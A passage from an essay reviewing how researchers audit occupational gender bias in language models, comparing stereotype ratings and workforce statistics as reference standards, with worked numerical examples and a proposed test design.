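Bas (2024), in *Assessing Gender Bias in LLMs*, got the opposite result with five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. The prompt contained a sentence such as "Accountant maintains financial records and prepares budgets" and required a one-word answer, "male" or "female". Bas used the probabilities that each model gave to male and female words, rather than counting answers over many runs. All five models were closer to the BLS figures for 2023 than to Kennison and Trofe's ratings from 2003.

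However, the two comparisons used different lists of occupations, 404 for the ratings and 316 for the BLS figures. A model could be closer to the BLS figures on average just because a larger share of the jobs on that list are easy to match.

The way Bas measured closeness matters too. Kullback–Leibler divergence is a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If p is the model's probability that the worker is a man and q is the standard's share of men, the divergence for one occupation is

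p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The divergence is 0 when the two match. The next table gives the divergence for a model that assigns a 99% probability to the worker being a man.

| Men in the job according to the standard | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 97% | 0.009 |
| 85% | 0.124 |
| 50% | 0.637 |

Suppose that 97% of the workers in a job are men and that people's ratings convert to 85%. Both standards treat this as a man's job, but a model that gives men a probability of 99% diverges 13 times as much from the ratings as from the workforce share. A model that has to answer in one word may well give lopsided probabilities, which tend to be closer to the more extreme standard, and workforce shares are usually more extreme than people's average answers. A model could therefore rank occupations exactly as people do and still be closer to the workforce on this measure, so Bas's result does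 not contradict the finding of Kotek and colleagues, who measured only the order of occupations.

Some of Bas's prompts also didn't match their BLS categories well. For example, the prompt for "models, demonstrators, and product promoters" described a model who shows clothing. But these mismatches should make the workforce figures fit worse, so they can't explain why those figures fit better.

### When order and level point to different standards

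Chen and colleagues compared both standards on the same 106 occupations, again using the 2003 ratings and BLS figures for 2023. Their ten models wrote stories, so the researchers could compare the share of men in each occupation as well as the order of the occupations. The last two columns of the table give the average difference between the model's share of men and each standard's, in percentage points.

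| Model | Tau with ratings | Tau with workforce | Men compared with ratings | Men compared with workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.70 | 0.64 | −25.4 | −20.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.74 | 0.66 | −19.4 | −14.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.61 | −33.8 | −28.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.62 | −22.6 | −17.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.67 | 0.59 | −27.2 | −21.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.54 | −24.4 | −19.0 |
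| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.64 | 0.55 | −27.9 | −22.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.64 | 0.56 | −34.6 | −29.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 0.34 | −22.9 | −17.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.64 | 0.54 | −24.9 | −19.5 |

Every model's ranking of the occupations by gender agrees better with the ratings than with the workforce statistics, by between 0.03 for GPT-4o and 0.12 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Every model also writes a smaller share of men than either standard would predict. Across the ten models, women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 of the occupations, while men did in only 5. The average share of men is still closer to the workforce statistics than to the ratings for all ten models.

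An example with four invented jobs shows how this can happen. The figures are percentages of men.

| | Workforce | Ratings | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Job B | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| Job C | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Job D | 90 | 95 | 70 |

The model's order, from fewest to most men, is A, C, B, D. The ratings have the same order, so all six pairs of jobs agree and tau is 1. The workforce order is A, B, C, D, which reverses B and C. The other five pairs agree, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

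The model's shares of men are 15, 30, 30 and 25 points below the ratings, an average of 25, and 5, 0, 30 and 20 points below the workforce statistics, an average of 13.75. The model follows people's beliefs about which jobs are more male, but it writes so few men that its shares are closer to the workforce statistics, which are lower on average than the ratings.

In Chen and colleagues' results, the two gaps in level differ by 5.4 points for every model. The average gap is the model's average share of men minus the standard's, and the ratings, once converted to percentages, average 5.4 points more male than the workforce. Any model that writes fewer men than both standards will therefore be exactly 5.4 points closer to the workforce. All ten results on level reflect this same difference between the standards, which depends on how the researchers converted a seven-point scale to percentages,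 whereas the ten results on order depend on what the models wrote.

### What shifts the level

Chen and colleagues suspect that the surplus of women comes from the later stages of training, when developers teach a model to give helpful and harmless answers. To check this, they tested GPT-2 XL, an older model that did not go through these stages, and found that 82.0% of its main characters were men. But GPT-2 XL also differs from newer models in size and training text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the later stages.

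*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) follows one model, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, through its training. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released a copy from each stage. The base model has only learned to continue text. Developers then train it on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on tasks whose answers a program can check.

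The researchers asked each version for short narratives about workers in 15 occupations and told it to fill in missing details such as name and gender. They varied whether the worker had a university degree and how much randomness the model used, and collected 9,600 narratives. A second model identified each worker's gender. It was right 90.5% of the time on other narratives for which the researchers had specified the gender.

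Compared with the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after the first of the later stages, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. Odds are the number of women divided by the number of men, so the same multiplier changes the percentage of women by different amounts depending on the starting percentage. The table applies the three multipliers to three imaginary occupations.

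| Women in the base model's narratives | After example answers | After paired answers | After checkable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 24% | 26% |
| 50% | 70% | 73% | 76% |
| 90% | 95% | 96% | 97% |

The odds of a female character rise a great deal, but the order of the occupations stays the same. The order could not change in this table, because the statistical model behind the multipliers assumes that each stage has the same effect on the odds in every occupation. Better evidence comes from the narratives themselves, in which the most male-dominated occupations remained the least likely to have female characters. Averaged over all the stages, the odds of a female character were 8.21 times as high for secretaries as for artists, and 0.006 times as high for carpenters as for artists.

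Some of the increase between the base model and the first later stage could come from a change of prompt. The base model can't follow instructions, so the researchers gave it the opening of a text to continue. The later versions all received the same prompts, but the uncertainty ranges for their three multipliers overlap heavily. The evidence that later training as a whole raised the share of women is therefore stronger than the evidence that each stage added to it.

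The base model already produced a higher share of women than the BLS figures for nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues examined before choosing their 15, so the surplus did not begin with later training. The example answers used in the first stage of that training don't explain the increase, because female words such as "she" and "mother" were only 7.7% more common in them than male words, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men.

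These results support the idea that training can move the level without changing the order much. They don't show whether the order fits stereotype ratings or the workforce better, because the researchers compared the narratives only with BLS figures, which they describe as a reference point and not a target.

In newer models, the share of women can be so high across occupations that the occupations can hardly be ranked by it. Zheng and colleagues analyzed stories set in the United States about doctors, nurses, engineers, teachers, chief executives and cleaners, with 30 stories per job from each of six models. They compared the share of women with BLS workforce figures and with the resident population, using a distance that runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap. Average distances ranged across the models from 0.21 to 0.33 for the workforce and from 0.15 to 0.28 for the population.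 All six models were farther from the workforce than from the population, by 0.03 to 0.06.

These small differences are averages of much larger ones, some positive and some negative. For a model whose characters are all women, the distance from the population is 0.31 for every job, but the distance from the workforce is 0.07 for nurses and 0.46 for chief executives. An audit with more jobs like nursing would have found the same model closer to the workforce than to the population.

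GPT-5.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3.7-Max were all the same distance from the population, about what one would expect if nearly every main character were a woman. A model that makes nearly every main character a woman doesn't rank the jobs by gender, so an auditor has no ranking to compare with beliefs or employment.

The level can also shift toward men. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) tested four models on pictures in which the person's gender was unclear. The models classified hairdressers as men 88% to 97% of the time, although 92% of US hairdressers are women. They also classified most babysitters as men, and two of the four did the same with preschool teachers. The models classified no mostly male occupation as mostly female. An auditor would find a strong male default using only this test and the reverse using only stories, so a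 result about level is specific to the kind of task as well as the model.

### Why two correlated standards are hard to separate

An auditor can tell which standard a model's order follows only from pairs of occupations that the two standards put in opposite orders, because all other pairs count equally for both. In the four-job example, jobs B and C accounted for the whole difference between a tau of 1 and a tau of 0.67.

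The number of such disputed pairs depends on how well the standards agree. Suppose they agree about as well as the British students' estimates and the official figures did for well-matched roles. The correlation there was 0.849, which corresponds to a tau of roughly 0.65, so the two standards would order 17.5% of pairs differently. That is about 76 of the 435 pairs in the pronoun test and 974 of the 5,565 pairs in the story test. If there are no ties, the published taus then imply how often the models' order matched the ratings in disputed pairs.

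| Test | Difference between the two taus | Disputed pairs in which the model sides with the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Kotek and colleagues, "he" | 0.17 | 74% |
| Kotek and colleagues, "she" | 0.03 | 54% |
| Chen and colleagues, average of ten models | 0.08 | 62% |
| Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o | 0.03 | 54% |

In pairs where the two standards disagree, a model whose output was unrelated to either would match the ratings 50% of the time. The typical story-writing model matches the ratings in most of these pairs, but it matches the workforce statistics in more than a third.

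Both papers report statistically significant correlations, which means that each tau is reliably above zero. That is unsurprising for either standard. Showing that the two taus reliably differ from each other would take a separate test that allows for the correlation between the standards.

That test can be done roughly under the same assumption about how well the standards agree. It suggests that the average difference in the story test is larger than chance would usually produce with 106 occupations, but that GPT-4o's difference is not. In the pronoun test, the difference for "he" would pass if the 30 occupations were independent, but would narrowly fail if they were equivalent to only 15 independent ones. The difference for "she" would fail by a wide margin.

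The ten models all lean the same way, but their results are not ten independent confirmations. Chen and colleagues compared every model with the same two lists, so an unusual rating or a badly matched category affects all ten results. The models are also related, since three are versions of Gemma 2 and four are versions of Gemini.

The story test also has poor matches between words and categories. Chen and colleagues had separate ratings for "writer" and "author", but the BLS has one row for both. Such mismatches could partly explain why the ratings fit better than the BLS figures.

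The standards also come from different years. The ratings in three of the four audits date from 2003 or earlier, while the BLS figures in the story test and in Bas's study are for 2023. The older ratings may fit old training text better because of their age. An auditor could check this by repeating the comparison with BLS figures for 2003. If those fit as well as the ratings do, the ratings' better fit has more to do with their age than with the beliefs they measure. Farkas and Németh had older workforce data instead, comparing translations from 2020 with a recent survey and a 2011 census.

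### A test that could separate the standards

A better test would start with pairs of occupations that the two standards rank differently, rather than a general list that may contain too few of them. In 2025 women were 62.7% of US pharmacists and 43.7% of cooks. Suppose a new survey found that people believed women were 45% of pharmacists and 55% of cooks (both figures invented). A model that matches the workforce should then make pharmacists women more often than cooks, and one that matches beliefs should do the opposite. Carpenters and nurses would not help, however clearly the model distinguishes them, because both standards rank them in the same order.

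The survey, the prompts and the statistics would have to describe the same jobs. The auditor could choose rows from the BLS table first, leave out those that cover several jobs or are close to the 50,000-worker limit, and use the remaining names in both the survey and the prompts. Asking people for percentages would avoid converting from a rating scale, and asking them now would give both standards the same date. Without these steps, many of the disputed pairs would be like the case of the British butlers, whose official figure was wrong.

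The test should also show which jobs the model tends to give to women, even if the model writes mostly about one gender. An auditor could ask for a scene with a pharmacist and a cook, one a man and the other a woman, and record which job goes to the woman. The model would then have to write equal numbers of women and men, as in the pronoun test, but it would still be writing a story. Half of the prompts should mention the cook first, in case the model tends to give the first job to a man. Asking for one man and one woman could make the purpose of the test more obvious, so it would be worth checking some pairs with ordinary stories as well.

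If a model agrees with the ratings in 70% of disputed pairs, the auditor would need about 47 pairs with no occupations in common to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% significance level. If the true figure is 62%, as the story test suggests, the auditor would need about 134 pairs, or 268 different occupations. The BLS publishes percentages for only a little over 300 occupations, and most of those would not belong to a usable pair.

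One solution is to choose pairs on which the standards disagree widely, since a language model's preference should be clearer there. Another is to use each occupation in several pairs and allow for the overlap in the analysis, for example by recalculating the result many times with different random selections of occupations. An auditor could also put both standards into one statistical model, as Garg and colleagues did with news articles, to see whether each still predicts the output when the other is held constant. That method uses every occupation, but the standard with more errors will seem to matter less than it does.

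## The argument for using stereotype ratings

Researchers who compare models with stereotype ratings usually state only part of their reasoning. The full argument has four premises:

1. A stereotype is a belief that people share about a group, not a fact about employment.
2. To show that a model is stereotyping, an auditor must show that its output follows the belief.
3. Stereotype ratings measure the belief.
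4. Models learn from text, and text carries what people believe.

If these premises are true, ratings are the right reference standard for diagnostic use. The conclusion would follow even without the premise about text, but that premise explains how a model could come to follow people's beliefs, which makes a match with the ratings less likely to be a coincidence.

Different authors supply different parts of the argument. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025), a study of bias benchmarks, traces the concept of a stereotype to Walter Lippmann's 1922 book *Public Opinion* and defines stereotypes as structured sets of beliefs about the personal attributes of a social group's members. According to *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022), a measure of bias in language software should give higher values to words that people stereotype, and researchers should check such measures against data from people.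 Kotek and colleagues relied on the premise about text when they chose their occupations from surveys instead of labor statistics.

### Three test cases

Women are 87.3% of US registered nurses and 62.7% of pharmacists. Suppose, as before, that survey respondents believe women are only 45% of pharmacists, and that they also believe women are 80% of nurses. The table shows what an auditor would conclude from three invented results. The last column is for audits that, like WinoBias, classify a job as stereotypically female if most of its workers are women.

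| Share of women in the model's stories | Compared with ratings | Compared with workforce shares | Compared with a label based on the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses, 84% | Follows the belief | Close to employment | Follows the "stereotype" |
| Pharmacists in Model X, 45% | Follows the belief | Too few women | Goes against the "stereotype" |
| Pharmacists in Model Y, 63% | Departs from the belief | Matches employment | Follows the "stereotype" |

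The result for nurses fits both the stereotype ratings and the workforce statistics, so it can't show what the model has learned. An auditor can report that the output matches the stereotype, but not that the stereotype caused it.

Stereotype ratings help explain Model X's result. An auditor who had only the workforce share would see that the model's share of women was 18 points lower, but wouldn't know why. The survey ratings suggest that the model describes the profession as people imagine it. For Model Y, the ratings are evidence against stereotyping, because the model writes more female pharmacists than people would expect. An auditor would need the workforce share to find a possible explanation for the 63%.

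The labels in the last column are reversed for both pharmacist results. Ratings are clearly better than workforce shares for this purpose, at least for the minority of occupations where beliefs and employment fall on opposite sides of 50%.

A model can also match neither standard. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, a model shown a florist of unclear gender noted that such jobs "are typically associated with women" but still answered that the florist was a man. An auditor who used only ratings would correctly find that the model didn't follow the stereotype about florists. Ratings help to detect stereotyping, but this model apparently has another kind of gender bias, which is to treat men as the default.

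### Is a stereotype separate from the facts?

*This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;* (2023), a review of bias tests, found that some papers define stereotypes as commonly held beliefs and others as negative beliefs. Occupational ratings don't measure negative beliefs, because believing that most nurses are women doesn't disparage nurses. The argument for using ratings therefore works only if stereotypes are defined as commonly held beliefs, and auditors can state which definition they use.

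The premise may also separate beliefs from facts too sharply. Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi write that occupational stereotypes are "shaped by subjective factors and *not* objective reality", and therefore resist contrary evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the correlations of about 0.85 and 0.89 between perceived and official shares, or with the theory at the start of their paper that people form ideas about gender by observing what men and women do.

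The argument can apply even when a stereotype is accurate. Someone who believes that most nurses are women is right, but they are still stereotyping if they hear that a nurse called and feel sure the nurse was a woman. The premise requires only that the belief and the employment figure are different things, which an auditor can measure separately even when they agree.

### What people don't report

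Some people may associate a job with men without saying so, because they want to seem fair or because they aren't aware of the association. Psychologists try to measure such automatic associations with the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words as fast as they can using two keys. In one round, words for men might share one key with words about engineering, while words for women share the other key with words about teaching. Another round swaps the pairings. People who sort faster in the first round associate engineering more strongly with men.

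White and White (2006), in *Implicit and Explicit Occupational Gender Stereotypes*, used this test on three occupations. The earlier ratings had placed engineers at the masculine end, elementary school teachers at the feminine end, and accountants in the middle. The test agreed with people's stated ratings for engineers and teachers, but accounting came out as more masculine on the test than in the stated ratings. The researchers concluded that this casts doubt on reports of declining stereotypes about such jobs.

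Accountants are an example of how much this could matter in an audit. People rate the job as roughly neutral, and most US accountants are now women, but people automatically associate the job with men. A model that made 70% of its accountants men might seem to exaggerate people's beliefs when it had only learned an association that they don't report. Kotek and colleagues concluded that the models they tested amplify bias beyond people's perceptions, and that conclusion would be weaker if stated ratings understate people's associations.

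Whether an automatic association counts as a stereotype depends on the definition. *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language* (Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues, 2021) defines stereotypes broadly, as widely shared associations between social groups and attributes, and automatic associations fit that definition. A definition that requires belief would exclude them, because a person can automatically associate accounting with men while sincerely believing that most accountants are women.

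The disagreement over accountants is a reason for caution about jobs in the middle of the list, but not a good reason to replace ratings with implicit tests. White and White studied only three occupations, and *Undesirable Biases in NLP* warns that researchers have questioned the validity of the Implicit Association Test. The test also gives no percentage to compare with a model's output, and an auditor would need many versions of it to cover a hundred jobs. *Online images amplify gender bias* had participants rate individual occupations explicitly, but its implicit test covered only the general association of men with science and women with liberal arts.

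Charlesworth and colleagues doubt surveys more broadly, arguing that people's answers are individual reports and can't show that a whole society shares a stereotype. This doubt is greater when all the raters are students. But if a belief is widely shared, different groups should give similar answers, as the students in seven languages and the rail commuters in McCauley and colleagues' study largely did. Nobody seems to have checked the big lists of student ratings against a representative sample from the same country, so the exact percentages are less certain than the order of the occupations.

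### Does text carry people's beliefs?

There is good evidence that ordinary language associates occupations with gender. Charlesworth and colleagues trained word embeddings on seven collections of English, totalling more than 65 million words, which included young children's conversations with their parents, adults' telephone calls, books, films and television. Of the 82 occupations that occurred in at least one collection, 79% leaned noticeably toward male or female words, although many of these results were not statistically significant. "Nurse" was among the six most female occupations in six of the seven collections.

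The researchers compared the occupations only with BLS figures from 1998, so the correlation of 0.53 doesn't show that the text followed beliefs rather than employment. Much of the remaining variation is probably noise, because Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan found a correlation of 0.90 using a far larger body of text. Noise may explain why "sheriff" was one of the six most female occupations in the speech of the children, who were about three years old on average.

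Charlesworth and colleagues compared text with people's ratings of personality traits. For 23 adjectives, the associations in text correlated at 0.72 with how adults had classified the same words in 1975. The best evidence for occupations is still the study of news articles by Garg and colleagues, in which ratings explained more of the variation than workforce shares did.

Text associates far more occupations with men than people do. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) studied Dolma, the public collection of text that the Allen Institute for AI used to train an earlier OLMo model. For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words in sentences that mentioned the job. Only 28 occupations, or 13%, appeared more often with female words. People believe that women are the majority in more jobs than that. In the Hungarian survey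 by Farkas and Németh, for instance, respondents saw about a third of the occupations as feminine. The counting method explains some of the difference, because a sentence like "he thanked the nurse" adds to the male count for nurses. But people probably also write about men more often.

The base model exaggerated this imbalance. The average distance from an even split was 25 percentage points in the text and 35 in the model's output. Later training changed the output so much that the final version overrepresented women in most occupations compared with the workforce. Its correlation with the original text fell to moderate or low. Women's share rose most in fields such as science and engineering and least in manual jobs. Some of this change may come from the prompts, because the base model received unfinished sentences and the later versions received questions.

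The premise about text is therefore more reliable for the order of occupations than for the level, and more reliable for base models than for the chat models that most people use. All ten chat models that Chen and colleagues tested still ranked occupations much as people do, but an auditor can't assume that a chat model will follow the beliefs in its training text.

The age of the ratings is another problem because no single list can fit training text from many decades. In Charlesworth and colleagues' study, the books, mostly published before 1923, linked occupations with men on average, while the more recent speech, films and television showed almost no overall lean toward either gender. These collections differ in more than age, so the comparison is only suggestive. "Pharmacist" was the eighth most male of the 82 occupations. This may reflect older writing about a profession that is now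 mostly female, although the word may not have occurred often. Researchers can address the problem by comparing a model with ratings from more than one period and reporting whether the conclusion changes.

To find out what a model learned from text, an auditor could skip the survey and compare the model with the text directly, as Thaler and colleagues did. This requires the training data, which few developers publish. The comparison would also show only how well the model learned the text, not whether the text reflects beliefs, employment or just a habit of writing about men.

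### Does a match show what caused the output?

Even if a model's output matched stereotype ratings perfectly, that wouldn't prove that people's beliefs caused the output. Kotek and colleagues acknowledge that they measured gender bias indirectly and that some other factor could explain their correlations.

A model's choices might reflect the workers' status rather than their occupations. Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi note that people tend to think of prestigious and well-paid occupations as masculine. In about half of the 15 pairs in the test by Kotek and colleagues, the worker in the male-rated job clearly outranks the other, as with the executive and the secretary. A model that connected "he" with whoever is in charge would choose the male-rated job in all of these pairs, even if it had learned nothing about executives. Swapping the pronouns and the positions of the workers doesn't rule this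 out. The model would still be stereotyping, but its stereotype would be about men and authority, not about occupations. Pairs in which neither worker outranks the other, such as the groundskeeper and the florist, could help to distinguish the two explanations.

Asking the models for their reasons doesn't help much. In two sentences that differed only in the pronoun, a model matched "he" to the professor and "she" to the teaching assistant. It gave the same explanation for both choices, that the pronoun referred to the closest noun.

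An experiment would provide better evidence. Researchers could train two copies of a small model on the same text, except with the genders swapped in one copy's passages about pharmacists, and check whether the two models describe pharmacists differently. A difference would show that the text shaped the output, though not why the writers had described pharmacists as they did.

Many audits don't need evidence about causes. If the aim is to warn users that a model's pharmacists resemble the public's idea of pharmacists more than they resemble real ones, the auditor only has to show the resemblance. Evidence about causes is needed only to claim that the model learned the pattern from people's beliefs, or to recommend a way of removing it.

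### Why ratings are not a target

Nobody proposes that models should reproduce stereotype ratings. Kotek and colleagues argue that leaving biased output unchanged would make sense only for a product meant to reflect and amplify society's biased beliefs, which they say is certainly not the goal of the vast majority of products. A model that imitates survey participants for research would be an exception, but its task is to describe people's beliefs about pharmacists rather than pharmacists themselves.

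Such a target could also become circular. Reading enough stories by language models could influence what people expect of each occupation. The next survey would then partly measure the models' own output, and models would score well for agreeing with expectations they had helped create.

Rewarding models for being as far from the ratings as possible wouldn't work either. The model with the lowest possible tau would put the occupations in exactly the opposite order, with mostly female carpenters and mostly male nurses, so it would depend on the stereotypes as strictly as a model that copied them. A tau of zero is no better as a target, since a model could reach it by making 95% of carpenters and 5% of bakers women, as long as the rest of the list was equally scrambled. Ratings can show that a model follows people's beliefs too closely, but an auditor who wants to say how many carpenters should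 be women needs another standard.

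## The argument for using workforce statistics

An auditor who needs to decide what percentage of carpenters should be women could use workforce statistics, which give a figure for each of several hundred jobs. People make two separate arguments for using these statistics as a reference standard. The diagnostic argument is that official figures are more objective than opinion surveys, and that without them an auditor might call an accurate belief biased. The target argument is that a model's output ought to resemble the real workforce. The diagnostic argument could be correct even if the target argument is not.

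### Are official figures more objective?

Chen, C R and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs*, list objective labels for stereotypes among the requirements for a good bias test. They object to crowdsourced labels because people's judgments can vary widely. Their test, OccuGender, takes its jobs from the 2021 BLS table, 20 from among those with the highest shares of women and 20 from among those with the highest shares of men. On average, women hold 89.2% of the jobs in the female group, and men hold 94.4% of those in the male group.

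The OccuGender paper says that WinoBias and Winogender rely on crowdsourcing. That is wrong for their occupation data, because both tests took the gender percentages for each occupation from the BLS. OccuGender's labels are no more objective than theirs.

Official figures have practical advantages. Anyone who looks up the same row gets the same number, and the BLS publishes a new table every year, while the ratings in most audits date from 2003 or earlier. But two auditors can match a word like "cleaner" to different rows, and averages from a large survey are also repeatable. More importantly, workforce shares can serve as stereotype labels only where they match people's beliefs. It is safe to assume they match in OccuGender, which uses only extreme cases such as firefighters and maids.

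OccuGender's results show that using official figures to choose jobs is different from using them to judge a model's output. The test combines every job with 50 prompts. Half ask directly for the worker's gender, and the other half let the model reveal it through a pronoun. For the mostly female jobs, the ten models predicted a woman 54% to 86% of the time when asked directly and 55% to 87% of the time otherwise. The researchers conclude that the models have substantial gender bias. Yet all these figures are below the 89.2% of such jobs that women hold, partly because some answers used "they". An auditor who compared the output with the workforce would have to conclude that the models associate these jobs with women too weakly. *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* avoids this conclusion because it doesn't define how a model should ideally behave.

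### Telling accurate beliefs from mistaken ones

Khanna, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a better diagnostic argument in *Picturing Perceptions*. They point out that surveys and implicit tests rarely compare people's perceptions with population statistics, which makes it hard to tell an accurate perception of inequality from a distorted one. With their toolkit, researchers show people or AI systems pairs of face photographs, ask which person is likely to earn more, and compare the choices with US earnings data.

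A nationally representative sample of 283 American adults greatly underestimated the earnings of Asian Americans, the highest-earning group studied, and overestimated those of white and Latino men. GPT-5 had stronger biases than the participants and underestimated the earnings of women in every ethnic group. If the researchers had used only the participants' answers as their standard, a model that also underestimated Asian Americans' earnings would have looked accurate.

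This is a good reason to collect official figures, because nobody can call a belief mistaken without knowing the facts, but it doesn't show that the figures can replace stereotype ratings. Khanna and colleagues define bias as a systematic distortion, whereas a stereotype can be accurate. Their question also has a factual answer, at least for groups, but no fact determines the gender of an invented pharmacist in a story.

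Having to choose between two faces can also make a well-informed answer look biased. Suppose that a randomly chosen man earns more than a randomly chosen woman 60% of the time (an invented figure). Someone who knows this and wants to be right as often as possible should choose the man every time. GPT-5 may have seemed more biased than the participants partly because it chose more consistently.

### When a match hides a presumption

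The main objection to the diagnostic argument also rests on the difference between a group and its members. A model can match workforce statistics exactly and still assume that every nurse is a woman.

In 2025, women were 87.3% of US registered nurses. If a model gave "she" a probability of exactly 87.3% as the pronoun for a nurse, an audit that measures the model's probabilities, as Bas's did, would find a perfect match. But developers can set a model to always write its most likely word, and this model would then call every nurse "she".

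Suppose 1,000 people each ask the model to improve a letter about a nurse whose gender they don't mention, and 873 of the nurses are women and 127 are men.

| How the model chooses a pronoun | Women it calls "he" | Men it calls "she" | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the likelier pronoun | 0 | 127 | 127 |
| At random, "she" 87.3% of the time | 111 | 111 | 222 |
| "They", or a question to the user | 0 | 0 | 0 |

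The random method reproduces the official percentage, but it makes the most errors because the model has no information about which nurses are men. Always writing "she" makes fewer errors, though it is wrong for every man. An auditor who passes any model that matches the workforce would approve one that uses the random method and have no reason to look at individual cases. An auditor who compared that model with stereotype ratings would at least report that it follows people's expectations about nurses.

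A model can match the share of women within each job and still give women certain jobs too often. *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (2021) gave GPT-2 sentences about men and women and recorded the jobs it supplied. The share of women within each job was close to US data, though somewhat less extreme. But the five most common jobs for women accounted for 41% of the women, compared with 17% in the US data. For men, the figures were 24% and 14%. About 11% of the women were nurses, compared with about 4% of employed American women. Comparing shares within jobs cannot detect this, because a model that produces three times too many nurses of both sexes still has the right percentage of women among its nurses.

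### Should output resemble the workforce?

Some researchers already use official figures as a target. *Unboxing Occupational Bias* (2024), for example, tries to reduce bias by adding examples based on US labor data to a model's prompts. The argument is that people define equality differently, so employment figures give them a common standard.

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Different Bias Under Different Criteria*, turned this idea into a metric. They told a model to answer as a man or a woman living or working in the United States, and asked it to choose a suitable job from two occupations and "unknown". For each occupation, they subtracted how often the model chose it as a man from how often it chose it as a woman. They then calculated three scores:

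- Balance is the average size of these differences, ignoring their direction. A perfectly balanced model scores 0.
- Refusal is how often the model answers "unknown".
- Statistical alignment is the slope of a line that relates the differences to women's share of each job. The ideal is 2, because the differences can run from −1 to 1 while the shares run from 0 to 1.

The researchers also surveyed 58 people, 25 of whom had expertise in areas such as AI ethics. Participants saw a question such as "What is a more suitable job for a male living in the United States?" with the answers "carpenter", "designer" and "not sure". They had to pick the least objectionable answer for a chatbot to give. The table compares their choices with those of three of the models.

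| | Balance (ideal 0) | Refusal | Alignment (ideal 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey participants | 0.48 | 26% | 1.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | 3% | 1.95 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.07 | 28% | −0.14 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 0.21 | 20% | −0.81 |

GPT-4o mini is the most biased of these models if the standard is gender balance, but the least biased if the standard is the actual workforce. Llama 2's assignments are nearly balanced but unrelated to the workforce's gender split. Qwen2 tends to give women the jobs that men mostly hold, and men the jobs that women mostly hold, a pattern that the alignment score measures and the balance score does not.

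Ko and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions create a trade-off between balance and alignment. With the workforce shares they list for 40 occupations, a model exactly on the ideal line would have a balance score of about 0.46, so no model can score well on both measures.

The ideal slope of 2 is doubtful, because the right answer depends on the other job on offer. In the study, women make up 3% of carpenters and 55% of designers. If the two jobs were equally common, 95% of the women in them would be designers (55 / 58), compared with 32% of the men (45 / 142). The difference for designers is 0.63, but on the ideal line it would be 0.10, so a model that matched the workforce perfectly would miss the line.

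The survey is weak evidence that people want output to match the workforce. The question presupposes that some jobs suit men better, and "not sure" was the only way to reject that idea. Participants judged single answers, so nobody was asked how many women a hundred stories about carpenters should include. The researchers also didn't compare the choices with stereotype ratings. Because ratings and employment agree closely, people who chose the stereotypical job would have produced much the same slope.

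### Facts that come from past barriers

Kotek and colleagues disagree that models should match workforce statistics. They argue that a model that accurately reflects the small number of women in certain professions helps amplify bias, because that number is partly the result of past barriers that hindered women or kept them out. Adults exposed to stereotypes may adopt them and then discriminate, and children may change their hobbies, studies and career plans to fit what society seems to expect.

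Most of the research cited for these harms is about exposure to stereotypes in general, not about text that matches the workforce. Whether such text does harm probably depends on what readers already believe. People tend to think heavily male-dominated jobs are more mixed than they are, so stories in which 3% of carpenters are women could make their beliefs more extreme. But someone who still pictures pharmacists as men would see more women in accurate stories than they expect. The argument is a good reason not to treat the present workforce as automatically fair, but it doesn't show that every accurate portrayal does harm.

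### What a target needs to be justified

Zheng and colleagues go further and argue that an auditor has to make four commitments to justify using any set of percentages as a target.

| Commitment | What the auditor must decide | Their choice |
|---|---|---|
| Object and use | What to count, and for what purpose | Main characters in repeated stories, as a picture of today's society |
| Population | Whose representation matters, and why | Everyone who lives in the country named in the prompt |
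| Allocation | How much weight each person gets | The same for everyone |
| Measurement | Which data and categories to use | Official population figures |

For the United States, these four choices give a target of 49.8% women for every job, including chief executive and nurse, because none of the choices depends on the occupation.

A workforce target would count only people who now hold the job. Zheng and colleagues object that schooling, hiring, promotion and discrimination have all shaped this group. Even an accurate percentage can't show how much each of these contributed, or which of them should matter in a story. An auditor who makes it a target needs a separate reason for wanting the output to resemble the workforce, such as simulating a labor market or reconstructing a historical period. Zheng and colleagues accept workforce figures for such purposes and reject them only as a default.

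The argument for using the resident population rests on the premise that a story set in a country represents that country's public, which a person belongs to without having to get a particular job. Others may reject this premise, since the words "in the United States" don't prove it. If it is accepted, treating some residents as incompatible with a role requires justification.

The objection to workforce figures is convincing, but the case for 49.8% is weaker. A model that makes 33% of its chief executives women already addresses the concern that it might treat women as incompatible with the role. The premise about the public supports including women in every role, but does not by itself determine how often. The 49.8% figure comes from giving every resident equal weight. Zheng and colleagues say that this is a separate commitment, and that an auditor who rejects it has no target until they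 defend another rule for dividing the weight.

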